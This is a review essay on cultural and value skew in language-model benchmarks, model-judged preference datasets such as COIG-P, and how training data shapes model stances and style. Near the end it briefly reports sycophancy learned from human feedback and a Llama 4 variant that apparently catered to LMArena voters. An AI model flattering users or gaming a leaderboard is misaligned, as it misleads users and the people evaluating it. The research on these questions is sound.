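The best evidence of cultural skew comes from MMLU, a widely used English test for language models with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) had 200 annotators review 50 questions from each subject, 2,850 in total. At least three annotators judged whether each question required knowledge of a particular culture, region or English dialect. The researchers counted a question as culturally sensitive if at least half of its annotators thought it did.

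By this measure, 28% of the questions were culturally sensitive. The share was 68% in the humanities and about 3% in science, technology and mathematics. Western culture accounted for 86.5% of the culture tags, and nearly three quarters of the questions about Western culture required knowledge of the United States. North America accounted for 64.5% of the region tags and Europe for 20.4%.

Most of the culturally sensitive questions needed only geographical knowledge, and about 45% needed cultural knowledge. Multiplying 28% by 45% and 86.5% gives about 11%, so roughly one question in nine required knowledge of Western culture. That is still a large share for a test that developers translate and use around the world.

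A model can answer questions about a culture, such as those on American law, without sharing its values. The Moral Scenarios subject comes closer to values because it requires judgments of people's behaviour. Its instructions specify "moral standards in the US", whereas COIG's question about stress at work asks for the "correct" responses without naming a country. The annotators disagreed more about whether questions were culturally sensitive in Moral Scenarios than in any other subject.

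Translating a Moral Scenarios question leaves its answer key unchanged, so a model that answers correctly in Igbo or Vietnamese is still applying American standards.

MMLU is a test rather than alignment data, so its skew affects a model only indirectly. Singh and colleagues warn that developers who try to raise their scores on translated versions may fit their models to the test's cultural biases. When they compared 14 models, the rankings on culturally sensitive questions differed from those on the whole sample by an average of 5.7 rank changes, compared with 3.4 for the other questions. The choice of questions can therefore affect which model looks best. They didn't test whether trying to raise a score also changes a model's values.

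Researchers have since built more tests from local material. *MSQA* (2026) has 1,064 questions across 11 language groups, each with one answer that local evidence can confirm. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) compares 79 models on questions people originally wrote in local languages. Annotators marked whether each question needs local knowledge. Both test what models know about a culture, which is easier to measure than whether they share its values.

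The multiple-choice format can also make a model look better informed than it is. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and Anyanwu (2026) built a test from Igbo cultural sources, which native speakers checked. They conclude that pattern-matching can be mistaken for understanding when the questions are multiple-choice. Most of the models they tested had severe gaps in cultural knowledge in English, and the gaps were not significantly worse in Igbo.

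A local exam isn't necessarily about local culture. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) brings together official Estonian school exams, Swedish university entrance and medical licensing exams, and Danish citizenship and residence tests, among others, and finds that they differ markedly in how local their content is. A Swedish question for pharmacists may have the same answer in Brazil. The Danish tests are much more specific to one country, but they reflect its government as well as its people, because officials decide what newcomers ought to know about Denmark and test takers have no say in the questions.

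## Whose judgement counts when language models rank the answers?

COIG-P combines questions from Chinese forums and exams with answers that language models wrote and ranked. It therefore shows how much of the judgement of the people behind those sources remains when models rank the answers.

### From 92,784 questions to a million pairs

Wu, Ren and colleagues (2026) collected the questions for *COIG-P* from Chinese question-and-answer platforms (Zhihu, Baidu Tieba and Baidu Zhidao), the civil service aptitude test, and existing datasets, some of which they translated from English.

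They then removed near-duplicates by randomly dropping one of any two questions with a similarity score above 0.85. A worry that thousands of people phrase similarly can therefore end up as a single prompt, counting the same as a question that only one person asked.

Next, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B scored each question out of ten for harmlessness, usefulness and factual basis, and Wu and colleagues discarded those below 6. The scoring instructions put harmless but vague or confusing questions at 5 or 6, so a rambling post from somebody upset about their family might be discarded. In the earlier preprint, *COIG-P* (2025), Qwen2-72B instead scored questions on whether a typical user might ask them, and those below 5 were discarded. Both versions report exactly 92,784 remaining questions, so they may be two accounts of the same filtering.

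Fifteen models, ten from Chinese companies and five from American ones, then answered every question. For each question, Wu and colleagues picked one of eight models at random to score the answers out of ten, and no model scored its own answer. They dropped answers that scored below 5 and kept every pair whose scores were at least two points apart. For example, four answers scoring 9, 7, 6 and 4 would yield two pairs, 9 with 7 and 9 with 6.

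| Kind of question | Questions | Pairs | Pairs per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 37,323 | 702,398 | 18.8 |
| Mathematics | 27,259 | 155,872 | 5.7 |
| Logic | 8,816 | 54,617 | 6.2 |
| Coding | 7,774 | 40,213 | 5.2 |
| Continuing a novel | 6,682 | 34,483 | 5.2 |
| Role-play | 4,930 | 19,363 | 3.9 |
| Total | 92,784 | 1,006,946 | 10.9 |

Chat makes up 40% of the questions but 70% of the pairs. Neither version of the paper gives counts by source, so an outsider can't tell how many questions came from Tieba and how many from the exam.

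### What is left of the forum users and examiners?

Forum users and examiners influence only the mix of prompts, which Qwen2-72B then filters. The forum's own answers and votes are not used. The judge models receive a question and an answer but no official key, so examiners no longer determine which answers count as correct.

The instructions for judging chat answers list harmlessness first, then helpfulness, correctness and completeness. A correct and helpful answer with small flaws gets 5 or 6, and clearer, more thorough answers score higher. The instructions don't cover questions on which people's values differ. Suppose a user asks whether to give up a job abroad to look after a sick father. Two well-organised answers with opposite advice might both score 8, in which case they wouldn't form a pair. If the judge gave one an 8 and the other a 6, the label would record the judge's opinion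 about duty to parents, without any input from forum users.

Judges also decide what counts as harmful. A harmful answer should score 1, which removes it from the dataset, so it can't be used even as the losing answer in a pair. In one of Wu and colleagues' role-play examples, the model is told to play a criminal who has to keep his gang loyal during a bank robbery. The winning answer is a guide with sections on background checks and psychological control. The judge evidently treated this as harmless fiction, but another judge, or a person, might not have.

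People enter the process at the end, to check the labels. Three postgraduates who knew the field of language processing reviewed 240 pairs, 40 of each kind, and accepted 90.83% of them, from 85% in mathematics to 95% in chat and coding. (The 2025 version reports two postgraduates and the same percentages.) The postgraduates judged whether the winner was correct and closer to human preferences than the loser. They could see which answer had won, which made it easier to agree than in a blind choice. The check is decent evidence that the labels are sensible by these students' standards, but it doesn't show whether the people who asked the questions on Tieba would have agreed.

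### The case for model labels

Wu and colleagues give two reasons for avoiding human labels, which are that they cost a lot and that annotators are inconsistent.

Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026) paid $3,022.50 for 1,860 human judgements, or about $1.63 each, in the main round of their 12-country study, *CuBEs*. At that rate, one human judgement on every pair in COIG-P would cost roughly $1.6 million. By contrast, a small reward model that Wu's team trained on COIG-P scored 430,000 samples in 40 hours on one graphics processor, according to the 2025 version.

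Inconsistency is also a problem, since five annotators from the same country often give different answers, though some of what looks like inconsistency is disagreement about values. Model scores can fall close to the middle of a group's opinions. In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026), four people and several models rated statements on a scale from −2 to +2, and the models' combined score differed from the people's by only 0.33 to 0.59 on average, depending on the cultural dimension. A label near the middle is cheap and stable partly because it leaves out the disagreement.

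The third argument is for using several judges. UltraFeedback, an earlier English dataset, took its scores from a single model, and Wu and colleagues wanted to avoid building in that model's biases. Eight judges can solve this problem only if their biases differ.

### What GPT-4o's approval shows

To test COIG-P, Wu and colleagues trained five models on it with DPO and evaluated them on AlignBench, a Chinese test that covers reasoning, writing, role-play and professional knowledge. All five models' scores improved by 2% to 12%. The strongest, Qwen2.5-7B, went from 5.90 to 6.02 out of ten, and a weaker model based on Llama 3 went from 3.83 to 4.30.

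The grader was GPT-4o, which had also written some of COIG-P's answers and scored others. A higher score therefore means that GPT-4o rated a model's answers more highly after the model had trained partly on GPT-4o's own preferences. The gains are still meaningful. The Llama-based model's mathematics score rose from 3.40 to 3.93, and a grader's preferences probably matter less in mathematics than in an essay. But no human scored any of these results, even though the paper's title includes the phrase "Alignment with Human Values".

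Wu and colleagues also trained one base model on six Chinese preference datasets in turn. Its score fell from 4.96 to 4.75 after training on Zhihu-Rlhf-3k, a set of about 3,000 examples from Zhihu. Three other datasets also lowered the score, one of them to 3.54, while ZAKE raised it to 5.11. The comparison lists COIG-P at 5.47, but that row is identical to the main results for a different base model. The main results give 5.37 for this model, which is still the best score.

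The fall doesn't prove that Zhihu's preferences are bad for a model. The Zhihu set is over 300 times smaller than COIG-P, and a model would also have scored lower if it had learned something that Zhihu's readers like but GPT-4o rates lower. Training on only the chat pairs in COIG-P did little either, giving 4.97, barely above the starting point, while the much smaller set of novel continuations gave 5.29.

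The team's other benchmark, CRBench, does involve people. It contains 1,040 pairs from COIG-P for testing reward models, and GPT-4o picked the right answer in 87% of them. Three postgraduates chose the pairs, each working alone on two of the six kinds of question. They kept a pair only if they agreed with its label, and they left out sensitive topics such as sex and politics. The test therefore excludes pairs on which a student disagreed with the model judges, as well as many of the subjects on which people's values differ most. A high score on CRBench shows that a judge recognises a clear, correct answer when a model and a student already agree on it.

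### The values a reward model starts with

Wu's team built their Chinese reward model from Llama 3.1, an American model. In experiments by Christian and colleagues, Llama-based reward models ranked words about freedom and achievement higher than Gemma-based ones did, which suggests that the choice of base model could matter.

Christian and colleagues found the same split in ten published reward models that they hadn't trained themselves, using 54 versions of questions about the best or worst thing ever. The split extended to other moral vocabulary. When the question was about something good, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. The split between the underlying language models was wider in larger versions. The difference was still one of degree, since the ten highest-scoring words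 for the Llama-based models included more about love and relationships than about achievement.

Wu's reward model was trained on about half a million pairs, around five times as many as it took to close most of the gap between Llama and Gemma, so Llama's influence on it may be small. But Christian and colleagues also tested a published pair of reward models trained with a method designed to preserve more of the original language model, and the gap between those two was still large after more than 630,000 pairs.

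Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven reward models with the opinions of 60 groups of Americans on 493 survey questions. She is not the first to ask whose opinions models reflect, but earlier work mostly tested chatbots. Each reward model scored every possible answer, and a formula turned the scores into percentages that could be set beside a group's real answers:

share of answer c = e^(score of c) / sum of e^(score) over all the answers

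The models came closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education. They were furthest from some religious groups and from people at the political extremes. Different reward models put the groups in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 would mean identical orders. Agreement was strongest for income groups (0.91) and almost absent for citizens and non-citizens (0.05).

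The formula makes this result harder to interpret. If three answers score 0.2, 0 and −0.2, their shares are 40%, 33% and 27%. If they score 2, 0 and −2, the order is the same but the shares are 87%, 12% and 2%. A reward model that gives all the answers similar scores will therefore appear closest to whichever group is most evenly divided, even if it doesn't favour that group's views. This might explain part of the result, including the poor match with people at the extremes.

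### Do judges favour their own style?

Many model judges overrate their own answers, but not all do. *UDA* (2025) compared judges' ratings of their own answers with other judges' ratings of the same answers, and found biases ranging from −38% to +90% on one benchmark. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that a model may rank its own answer first because that answer really is better, which simpler measures don't account for. For example, GPT-4o gave itself 6.93 on AlignBench, the highest of any model Wu and colleagues list, but its answers may have merited that score.

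COIG-P does not let a model score its own answers, which removes the most obvious form of this bias. A judge can still favour answers that resemble its own, such as those from an older model by the same company. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) treats response style and post-training data as two possible sources of self-preference, and models from different companies can share both.

Formatting is a clear example of a preference that model judges share. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people compared 30 pairs of answers in which only one answer used markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type). They preferred the markdown version 57% of the time. Four of the five model judges preferred it 17 to 40 percentage points more often than the people did, and only GPT-4o came close to the human figure. With so few pairs and only two readers, that figure could easily be off by 13 points, but this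 doesn't account for the larger gaps. If most judges in a pool prefer markdown, adding another judge won't cancel the preference.

### Do judges agree with people from different countries?

Model judges usually agree with annotators when the task has a fairly definite answer. In *The Culture Within* (2026), two model judges agreed with annotators about 86% of the time on whether a response followed a documented cultural norm. When they disagreed, the model was usually stricter. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) reports agreement above 85% in most languages on whether a model had complied with a request for misinformation or refused it, though agreement was lower and more erratic in Igbo.

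Model judges agree with people less consistently when the task is to rate quality. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) compared five model judges with representatives of five African communities, who rated AI-generated stories about their own cultures. All five judges' scores correlated closely with the community's for the Luo (0.82 to 0.89), but less so for the Hausa (0.67 to 0.80). No judge did consistently well across all five communities. *JuICE* (2026) cites earlier evidence that judges tend to give middling scores in languages with less training data, so their uncertainty would look like a moderate opinion.

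Ayad and colleagues asked 60 annotators, five from each of 12 countries, to judge behaviour rather than quality. The annotators read short exchanges and said whether the AI showed a fault such as political bias or stereotyping. In one exchange about *usog*, a Filipino folk explanation for illness, the AI rejected usog as a cause but helped the user keep a record for the doctor, and annotators had to decide whether this encouraged a false belief. Only one of the 11 underlying questions got the same majority answer in every country, and on four, majorities in different countries gave opposite answers. Majorities in Pakistan, the Philippines and Nigeria saw stereotyping where those elsewhere saw it only partly or not at all.

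Some of these differences may come from the material, because a model rewrote the exchanges for each country and the annotators didn't all read the same text. The groups were also very small, and their members often disagreed. Ayad and colleagues measured agreement between annotators from the same country on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The average was 0.28, with 0.54 in Nigeria, 0.36 in the United States, 0.13 in India and 0.10 in France.

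The best model judges scored 0.63 against each country's majority answer. This is higher than the annotators' agreement with each other, but a majority of five is easier to agree with than a single person because it smooths out individual quirks. A fairer test would compare each annotator with the majority of the others. The judges did best in the countries where people agreed with each other most, which suggests that part of the shortfall elsewhere comes from divided opinion. In a country where opinion splits three to two, a judge that always sides with the three gets a perfect score even though it ignores the other two.

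### Does mixing judges mix values?

The most direct evidence comes from *Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), in which three American and three Chinese models rated 626 pictures of food, clothing and buildings from the two countries on a five-point scale. Five American and five mainland Chinese annotators rated the same pictures. Annotators mostly agreed within each group, but the two groups' ratings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.12. The paper gives the example of convenience-store food, which Americans associate with low quality and people in China associate with fresh, reliable meals.

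If judges took after the country that made them, a mixed panel would balance out. It didn't. These are the average errors on the Chinese pictures, where the two groups of people differed most:

| Judges | Error against Chinese annotators | Error against American annotators | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| American models | 1.00 | 1.74 | 0.74 |
| Chinese models | 0.88 | 1.92 | 1.04 |
| Half from each | 0.94 | 1.83 | 0.89 |

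Both sets of models were closer to the Chinese annotators. Drawing half the judgements from each set, much as COIG-P draws its judges at random, gives a lean of 0.89 towards those annotators. One set leans 0.15 more than this and the other 0.15 less, so mixing them averages out that difference but leaves the 0.89 lean.

The shared lean probably comes more from generous scoring than from Chinese values. The models hardly ever gave a picture 1 or 2 out of 5, even when the Americans did, so their ratings were closer to those of whichever group scored higher. On American pictures they were slightly closer to the Americans. Telling the models to answer as an American moved their ratings towards the Americans', but on the Chinese pictures only one of the six crossed the midpoint between the two groups. Giving them five rated examples didn't remove the lean either. The study had only ten annotators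 and chose its pictures partly to divide them, so it can't settle how models judge written advice, but the result is a reason not to assume that a Chinese model and an American one will disagree where Chinese and American people do.

Mixing judges should still help with leanings that differ between model families, such as whether they favour freedom or love, a difference Christian and colleagues found. It can do much less about leanings that most judges share, such as the preference for markdown or the similar order in which Elle's reward models ranked American groups.

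COIG-P's eight judges may not influence the dataset equally. A judge that scores three answers 5, 7 and 9 contributes three pairs, while one that ranks them in the same order but scores them 6, 7 and 8 contributes one. Judges that spread their scores out therefore have more influence than judges that bunch them together, even if each scores the same number of questions. Wu and colleagues don't report how many pairs each judge supplied, or compare the values of a model trained on all eight judges' labels with those of a model trained on one judge's.

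## Does the source of the data change a model's character?

When Wu and colleagues tested COIG-P, they asked GPT-4o to judge how good a model's answers were. Testing a model's character, meaning its stable tone, stances and habits, requires a different method.

Suppose a researcher wants to know if forum advice and exam answers give a model different views on whether a son should leave a job abroad to look after his father. She trains two copies of one model, one on each source, with the same method and amount of data, and asks both copies the same questions. Say the original model favoured staying abroad in 40% of its answers, the exam copy in 50% and the forum copy in 70%. The 20-point difference between the copies is the effect of the source. The exam copy's 10-point rise might come from the exam answers, or any further training might have caused it. To find out, she would need a third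 copy trained on unrelated data.

A researcher comparing models trained on exam data and forum data would need to repeat the training, because two runs on identical data can come out slightly different. If forum users wrote the questions and answers in one set and examiners wrote both in the other, she still wouldn't know whether the questions or the answers made the difference. She would need to have forum users and examiners answer the same questions, and train on each set of answers separately. Comparing finished products gives much weaker evidence, since a Chinese chatbot and an American one differ in nearly everything that went into them.

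### Riddles against Zhihu and exams

Bai, Du and colleagues (2025) made the best-known comparison of Chinese sources in *COIG-CQIA*. They collected about 45,000 examples from 18 sources, merged the sources into 12 groups, and fine-tuned separate copies of Qwen2-7B and Llama 2 13B on each group. GPT-4o then graded the copies' answers to about 200 Chinese test questions.

Ruozhiba is a Baidu Tieba board for riddles and absurd logic, where a typical question is whether seven in ten people are water in disguise, since the human body is 70% water. Surprisingly, training on 240 of these questions worked better than training on any other source.

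| Training data | Examples | Qwen2-7B score | Llama 2 13B score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruozhiba | 240 | 83.5 | 42.7 |
| Human-value sets | 1,007 | 72.8 | 39.9 |
| Zhihu | 8,837 | 63.7 | 26.5 |
| Exams | 5,120 | 62.9 | 38.0 |
| Xiaohongshu (lifestyle posts) | 1,508 | 36.9 | 16.3 |
| None (original model) | 0 | 53.7 | 6.9 |

Bai and colleagues think the riddles' traps and wordplay taught the models to reason. The base model and training method were the same for every source, but the amount of training was very different. With five passes through the data in batches of 128, 240 riddles give about 9 updates, while 8,837 Zhihu answers give about 345. The model trained on Ruozhiba therefore probably stayed much closer to the original Qwen, and may have kept more of its existing abilities.

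Its score in mathematics supports this. The Ruozhiba copy of Qwen got 90.5, compared with 46.2 for the original and 49.5 for the copy trained on exams. A couple of hundred riddles can't have taught it that much mathematics, so it probably already knew how to solve the problems and learned to present its answers in a way GPT-4o could follow or liked. The amount of training isn't the only factor, though, because Xiaohongshu supplied far fewer examples than Zhihu and led to a much lower score.

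According to the appendix, Bai and colleagues took the titles of Ruozhiba's 500 most upvoted threads and dropped those that were toxic or unusable as questions. People then identified the trap in each remaining question and prompted GPT-4 until it answered correctly. Describing the paper's first version, the newsletter Recode China AI instead reported that people wrote some of the answers and GPT-4 wrote the rest. On the dataset's discussion page at Hugging Face, one user asked where the answers came from, and another submitted a correction to line 214 of the Ruozhiba file.

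If the appendix is right, the forum's users contributed the questions and their votes helped choose them, but a model from the same family as the grader wrote the answers, whereas people wrote Zhihu's. When Bai and colleagues checked a sample of the whole dataset, they noticed that human web answers leave out the redundant detail that GPT-4 tends to add. A grader that rates such detail highly would favor the Ruozhiba copy's style for reasons unrelated to riddles. This can't explain everything either, because experts wrote about 90% of the human-value examples, and that source came second with both models.

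In *Learning from "Silly" Questions Improves Large Language Models, But Only Slightly*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the grader's influence. They had GPT-4 describe what makes Ruozhiba questions distinctive, which produced eight rules such as "Counterintuitive Thinking". GPT-4 then rewrote about 13,000 exam-style questions to fit each rule, leaving the answers unchanged. Zhu and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3 8B on the original questions and on each rewritten set, and tested them on MMLU, which has an answer key and so needs no grader.

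The best rewritten set scored 66.28, compared with 66.27 for the original questions, and none of the other seven sets beat the originals. Scores on individual subjects changed more. One rule raised the global facts score by about 5%, and another lowered the econometrics score by 6.14%. But Zhu and colleagues admit that GPT-4 mostly changed the questions' style and struggled to imitate their cleverness, so the experiment tested imitations of Ruozhiba rather than Ruozhiba itself. The results give some reason to doubt that absurd questions are good training material in general, but they don't show why the original 240 did so well.

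The ranking of sources also depends on the model. Exams and Zhihu scored almost the same when the model was Qwen, but exams led by 11.5 points when it was Llama. In the first version of the paper, according to Recode China AI, Yi-34B did best after training on Ruozhiba, but the smaller Yi-6B did better with exams than with Ruozhiba.

None of these scores measures values, because the test questions cover tasks such as summarising, classifying, brainstorming and writing code. The scores therefore can't show whether the human-value data kept models from leaning towards particular values, as Bai and colleagues say it did.

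### Has anyone tested forums directly against exams?

No published experiment appears to have trained one copy of a model on forum data and another on exam data, then compared their values. The nearest results are in COIG-CQIA, where Bai and colleagues also trained copies of Yi-6B and gave them SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of whether a model recognises unsafe or unethical behaviour.

| Training data | SafetyBench score |
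|---|---|
| Ruozhiba | 81.3 |
| Human-value sets | 79.1 |
| Exams | 77.6 |
| Xiaohongshu | 76.0 |
| Zhihu | 75.8 |

The copy of Yi-6B trained on exam questions scored 1.8 points higher on the safety test than the copy trained on Zhihu posts. Bai and colleagues suggest that open and varied social media content may be more harmful, but practice with exam questions could also help a model on a multiple-choice test. The copy trained on the riddle board scored higher than both, and higher than the copy trained on examples meant to teach human values, so the score evidently depends on more than the moral content of the training data. The paper gives no score for Yi-6B before this training, so it is unclear whether the Zhihu posts lowered the model's safety or the exam questions raised it.

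Even a large gap would have been hard to attribute to Zhihu's users, because their answers were heavily filtered. Bai and colleagues started with 10 million Zhihu answers and kept the 2 million with more than 50 upvotes. A filter for sensitive or potentially harmful keywords cut these to 100,000. GPT-4 scored the remaining answers out of ten, and about 8,000 scored above 8. According to the appendix, human reviewers then picked the best 5,600, although the paper's main table lists 8,837.

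Filtering by upvotes removed 80% of the Zhihu answers, the keyword rule removed 95% of the rest, and GPT-4 removed about 92% of what remained. The keyword rule was so strict that it may well have deleted many of the answers about politics, sex or religion, where Zhihu's users would differ most from examiners. A copy of the model trained on the remaining answers therefore shows the effect of imitating only the mildest and most GPT-approved fraction of Zhihu.

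There is indirect evidence that exam-like material can change a model's values. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer used multiple-choice questions to shift models' cultural values, so the format doesn't prevent such a change. But their questions were about a cultural disagreement, unlike most of the exam material in reinforcement learning.

A factual answer key might still have political effects. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) describes reward models trained on collections of true and false statements, including everyday and scientific facts. These models leaned left, as did existing reward models trained on ordinary human preferences. But the lean may partly come from the underlying language model, as Christian and colleagues found with words about freedom and love. It is therefore important here too to compare each reward model with the same model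 before training.

### Two sources of answers, two sets of stances

The strongest evidence that a data source can change a model's stances comes from Bhatia and colleagues' study of value drift in Llama 3 and Qwen 3. They fine-tuned copies of the same models on real conversations with ChatGPT from WildChat and on model-written instructions and answers from Alpaca.

To measure the models' stances, the researchers started with 8,100 prompts that people in 75 countries had written for PRISM. Many were factual, such as what the current immigration rate is, so the researchers kept only questions that called for a value judgement. They sorted these into 11 topics and sampled 50 from each. Every model answered each question five times. GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic, and two of the researchers agreed with its assessment in 92 of the 100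 cases they checked.

On immigration, the same Llama model's answers shifted differently depending on the training data. WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, as mentioned earlier. Alpaca raised it by only 0.01, but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. Models trained on WildChat were also more neutral on the other topics.

Bhatia and colleagues then looked at training examples that resembled their test questions. In WildChat, 72.3% of these were neutral, while in Alpaca 67% were supportive. Each model had picked up the stance most common in its data, although the compilers of both datasets were mainly trying to improve how well models follow instructions. The models did no worse on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, so the change in stance wasn't a side effect of a general loss of ability.

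WildChat's questions came from real users, some with strong opinions, but GPT-3.5 wrote many of the answers and tended to be neutral or to decline to take sides. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that the model trained on this data learned its neutrality from GPT-3.5 rather than from the users. If that's right, a developer who takes questions from Reddit and answers from a language model will mostly pass on the language model's stances.

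This remains an inference, because the two datasets differ in their questions as well as their answers. To separate the effect of the answers from that of the questions, researchers would have to train one copy of a model on WildChat's questions with GPT-3.5's answers, and another on the same questions with answers from a different source. Also, neither dataset contains forum replies or exam answer keys.

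### Do the labels matter as much as the answers?

Preference optimisation on UltraFeedback moved stances less than fine-tuning did, but the direction of the change depended on the training algorithm:

| Algorithm | Immigration: support | Immigration: oppose | Climate action: support | Climate action: oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | +0.11 | 0.00 | +0.20 | −0.01 |
| DPO | +0.02 | +0.10 | +0.01 | +0.10 |
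| SIMPO | +0.18 | −0.01 | +0.27 | −0.03 |

SIMPO is a variant of DPO that doesn't compare the model with its starting version during training. On the same preference data, SIMPO made the model more supportive of climate action, while DPO made it slightly more opposed. Bhatia and colleagues describe all these changes as low, but a change of 0.27 isn't negligible beside the 0.38 from fine-tuning on WildChat. Anyone who compared a model trained on forum data using DPO with one trained on exam data using SIMPO could easily mistake the effect of the algorithm for the effect of the source.

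Their experiment with a deliberate value gap comes closest to the ideal test for labels. They took prompts on the 11 topics from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF and had a Qwen model write one answer supporting a position and one opposing it, which gave 9,453 pairs. In one version of the dataset they labelled every supporting answer as better, and in the other they reversed the labels. The prompts and answers were identical, so apart from chance variation between runs, any difference between the two trained models had to come from the labels.

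PPO barely changed the model's stance on immigration, whether the labels favoured support or opposition, probably because the penalty for diverging from the starting model limited the change. Weakening the penalty allowed larger changes. When the labels favoured support, SIMPO raised it by 0.15, far less than DPO did. When the labels favoured opposition, DPO made the model more opposed, but opposition didn't become its main stance. The fine-tuned model had rarely opposed immigration, and DPO strengthens a stance more easily when the model already takes it often.

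This means the order of training could matter for forum data. If voters consistently favour a position that the model hardly ever takes after fine-tuning, their votes may have little effect, even when every pair offers a clear choice. The same votes could have a large effect on a model that already tends to favour that position. The pairs studied were also far more one-sided than the votes on any forum, where supporters and opponents both win some votes.

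### Popular posts and dark traits

One experiment varied the popularity of social media posts used in training and measured the models' personality afterwards. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (2025), Xing, Hong and colleagues sorted posts from Twitter, now X, into two sets of about 1.2 million tokens each. One set contained short posts with more than 500 likes, replies and reposts combined, and the other contained long posts with none. They trained copies of four models to predict the text of these posts, then trained every copy on the same 5,000 examples of instructions and answers.

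The personality test was a multiple-choice questionnaire with scores from 0 to 100. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

| Trait | Original model | After long, unpopular posts | After short, popular posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 |
| Narcissism | 33.5 | 21.9 | 47.0 |
| Machiavellianism | 17.8 | 23.7 | 33.0 |
| Agreeableness | 75.6 | 75.3 | 64.3 |

The model trained on popular posts scored 73.5 points higher on psychopathy than the original model, but the control model, trained on unpopular posts, also scored 37.5 points higher. The unpopular posts or the retraining that followed them caused that second increase, so without a control group the effect of popular posts would be overstated. The difference between the two trained models is 36 points, which is still very large.

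It is less clear how much of this is due to popularity. The popular posts were also much shorter, although Xing and colleagues report that popularity predicted the overall damage better than length did. The copy trained on popular posts had also become worse at reasoning, scoring 57.2 on one science test compared with 72.1 for the other copy. A model that skips steps when reading a question may give strange answers to a personality questionnaire without having acquired anything like a personality.

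The scores were also erratic. In a second experiment, Xing and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to separate low-quality posts from high-quality ones. Llama scored 46.1 for psychopathy after training on only low-quality posts and 25.8 after only high-quality posts, but 9.3 after a mixture with 80% low-quality posts. If the score rose with the share of low-quality posts, the mixture's score should have fallen between the other two.

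The experiment also used continued pretraining rather than alignment data, since the models learned to continue posts, not to answer anyone. The experiment makes it plausible that training on what a platform's users reward can change how a model comes across, but it does not establish that upvoted answers from AskCulinary would make a model narcissistic.

### Which manners do judges reward?

For tone and style, there is better evidence about what the labels favour than about what models learn from them. Movva and colleagues found that Reddit's voters rewarded jokes and slang, which PRISM's participants disliked. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, built a tool that makes similar comparisons using a fixed list of traits. For each pair of answers, a language model decides which one shows more of a trait, such as confidence or friendliness. The tool then calculates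 how strongly that trait goes with being preferred:

strength = relevance × (agreement − 0.5) / 0.5

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the two answers differ on the trait. Agreement is how often people preferred the answer with more of it. If one answer is more verbose in 80% of pairs and people choose it 60% of the time, the strength is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. A strength of zero means the trait doesn't help predict the label, and a negative strength means people tended to choose the answer with less of the trait.

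LMArena voters most rewarded structured formatting (0.17) and verbosity (0.16), ahead of factual correctness (0.11) and confident statements (0.10). They tended to reject answers that were more concise (−0.09), had an avoidant tone (−0.07) or admitted more uncertainty (−0.05). A model that learned all of these preferences would give long, structured answers in a fairly confident tone.

MultiPref, another dataset that Findeis and colleagues examined, has separate labels from experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo, which allows a comparison of the judges themselves:

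| Trait | Two sets of expert labels | Two sets of non-expert labels | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.30 and 0.32 | 0.37 and 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22 and 0.23 | 0.25 and 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More formal language | 0.10 and 0.11 | 0.12 and 0.13 | 0.17 |

All the judges rewarded the same traits, but experts did so least and GPT-4 Turbo most. Replacing experts with a model judge would therefore probably push a model further toward those traits. The gap between experts and GPT-4 Turbo was no more than 0.08 for any of them. Experts in MultiPref rewarded verbosity almost twice as much as visitors to LMArena did, which suggests that the choice of prompts and answers can matter more than the choice of judge.

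Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that these are correlations, and they didn't train any models on the labels. In one of their comparisons of finished models, GPT-5.5 explained a web acronym very briefly, while a Claude model was more talkative and used more bold text and emojis. But the companies don't disclose enough about their training data for anyone to trace either style to its source.

In two cases, a model's manner attracted public attention. OpenAI's models began to talk about goblins far too often because of a flaw in their personality training, and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 on LMArena was known for long answers full of emojis. The goblin case shows that training can create a habit nobody wanted. The Llama case looks like an attempt to please LMArena's voters, but the answers alone don't prove it.

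### Do people teach models to agree with them?

Researchers have traced sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, more closely than any other character trait. Many blame human feedback, on the theory that people reward answers that agree with them. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested this theory on three datasets in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They counted agreement as a fault only if the user's claim called for correction or caution, so agreeing that Paris is in France would not count.

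A language model rated how strongly each answer agreed with the user, and preferred answers were then compared with rejected ones. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in LMArena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment. Ties were the most common result in all three datasets.

The datasets differed more when the researchers separated the claims by type:

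| User's claim | HH-RLHF | LMArena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual and correct | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Moral or interpersonal, and contested | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Moral or interpersonal, and wrong | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

On LMArena, people seem to have liked agreement most when they were wrong about a moral or personal matter, but Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred answers that pushed back. The annotators were taking part in a project about differences in values, while LMArena's visitors were judging answers to their own questions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that the instructions and examples also differed, so the contrast can't show that one group likes flattery more.

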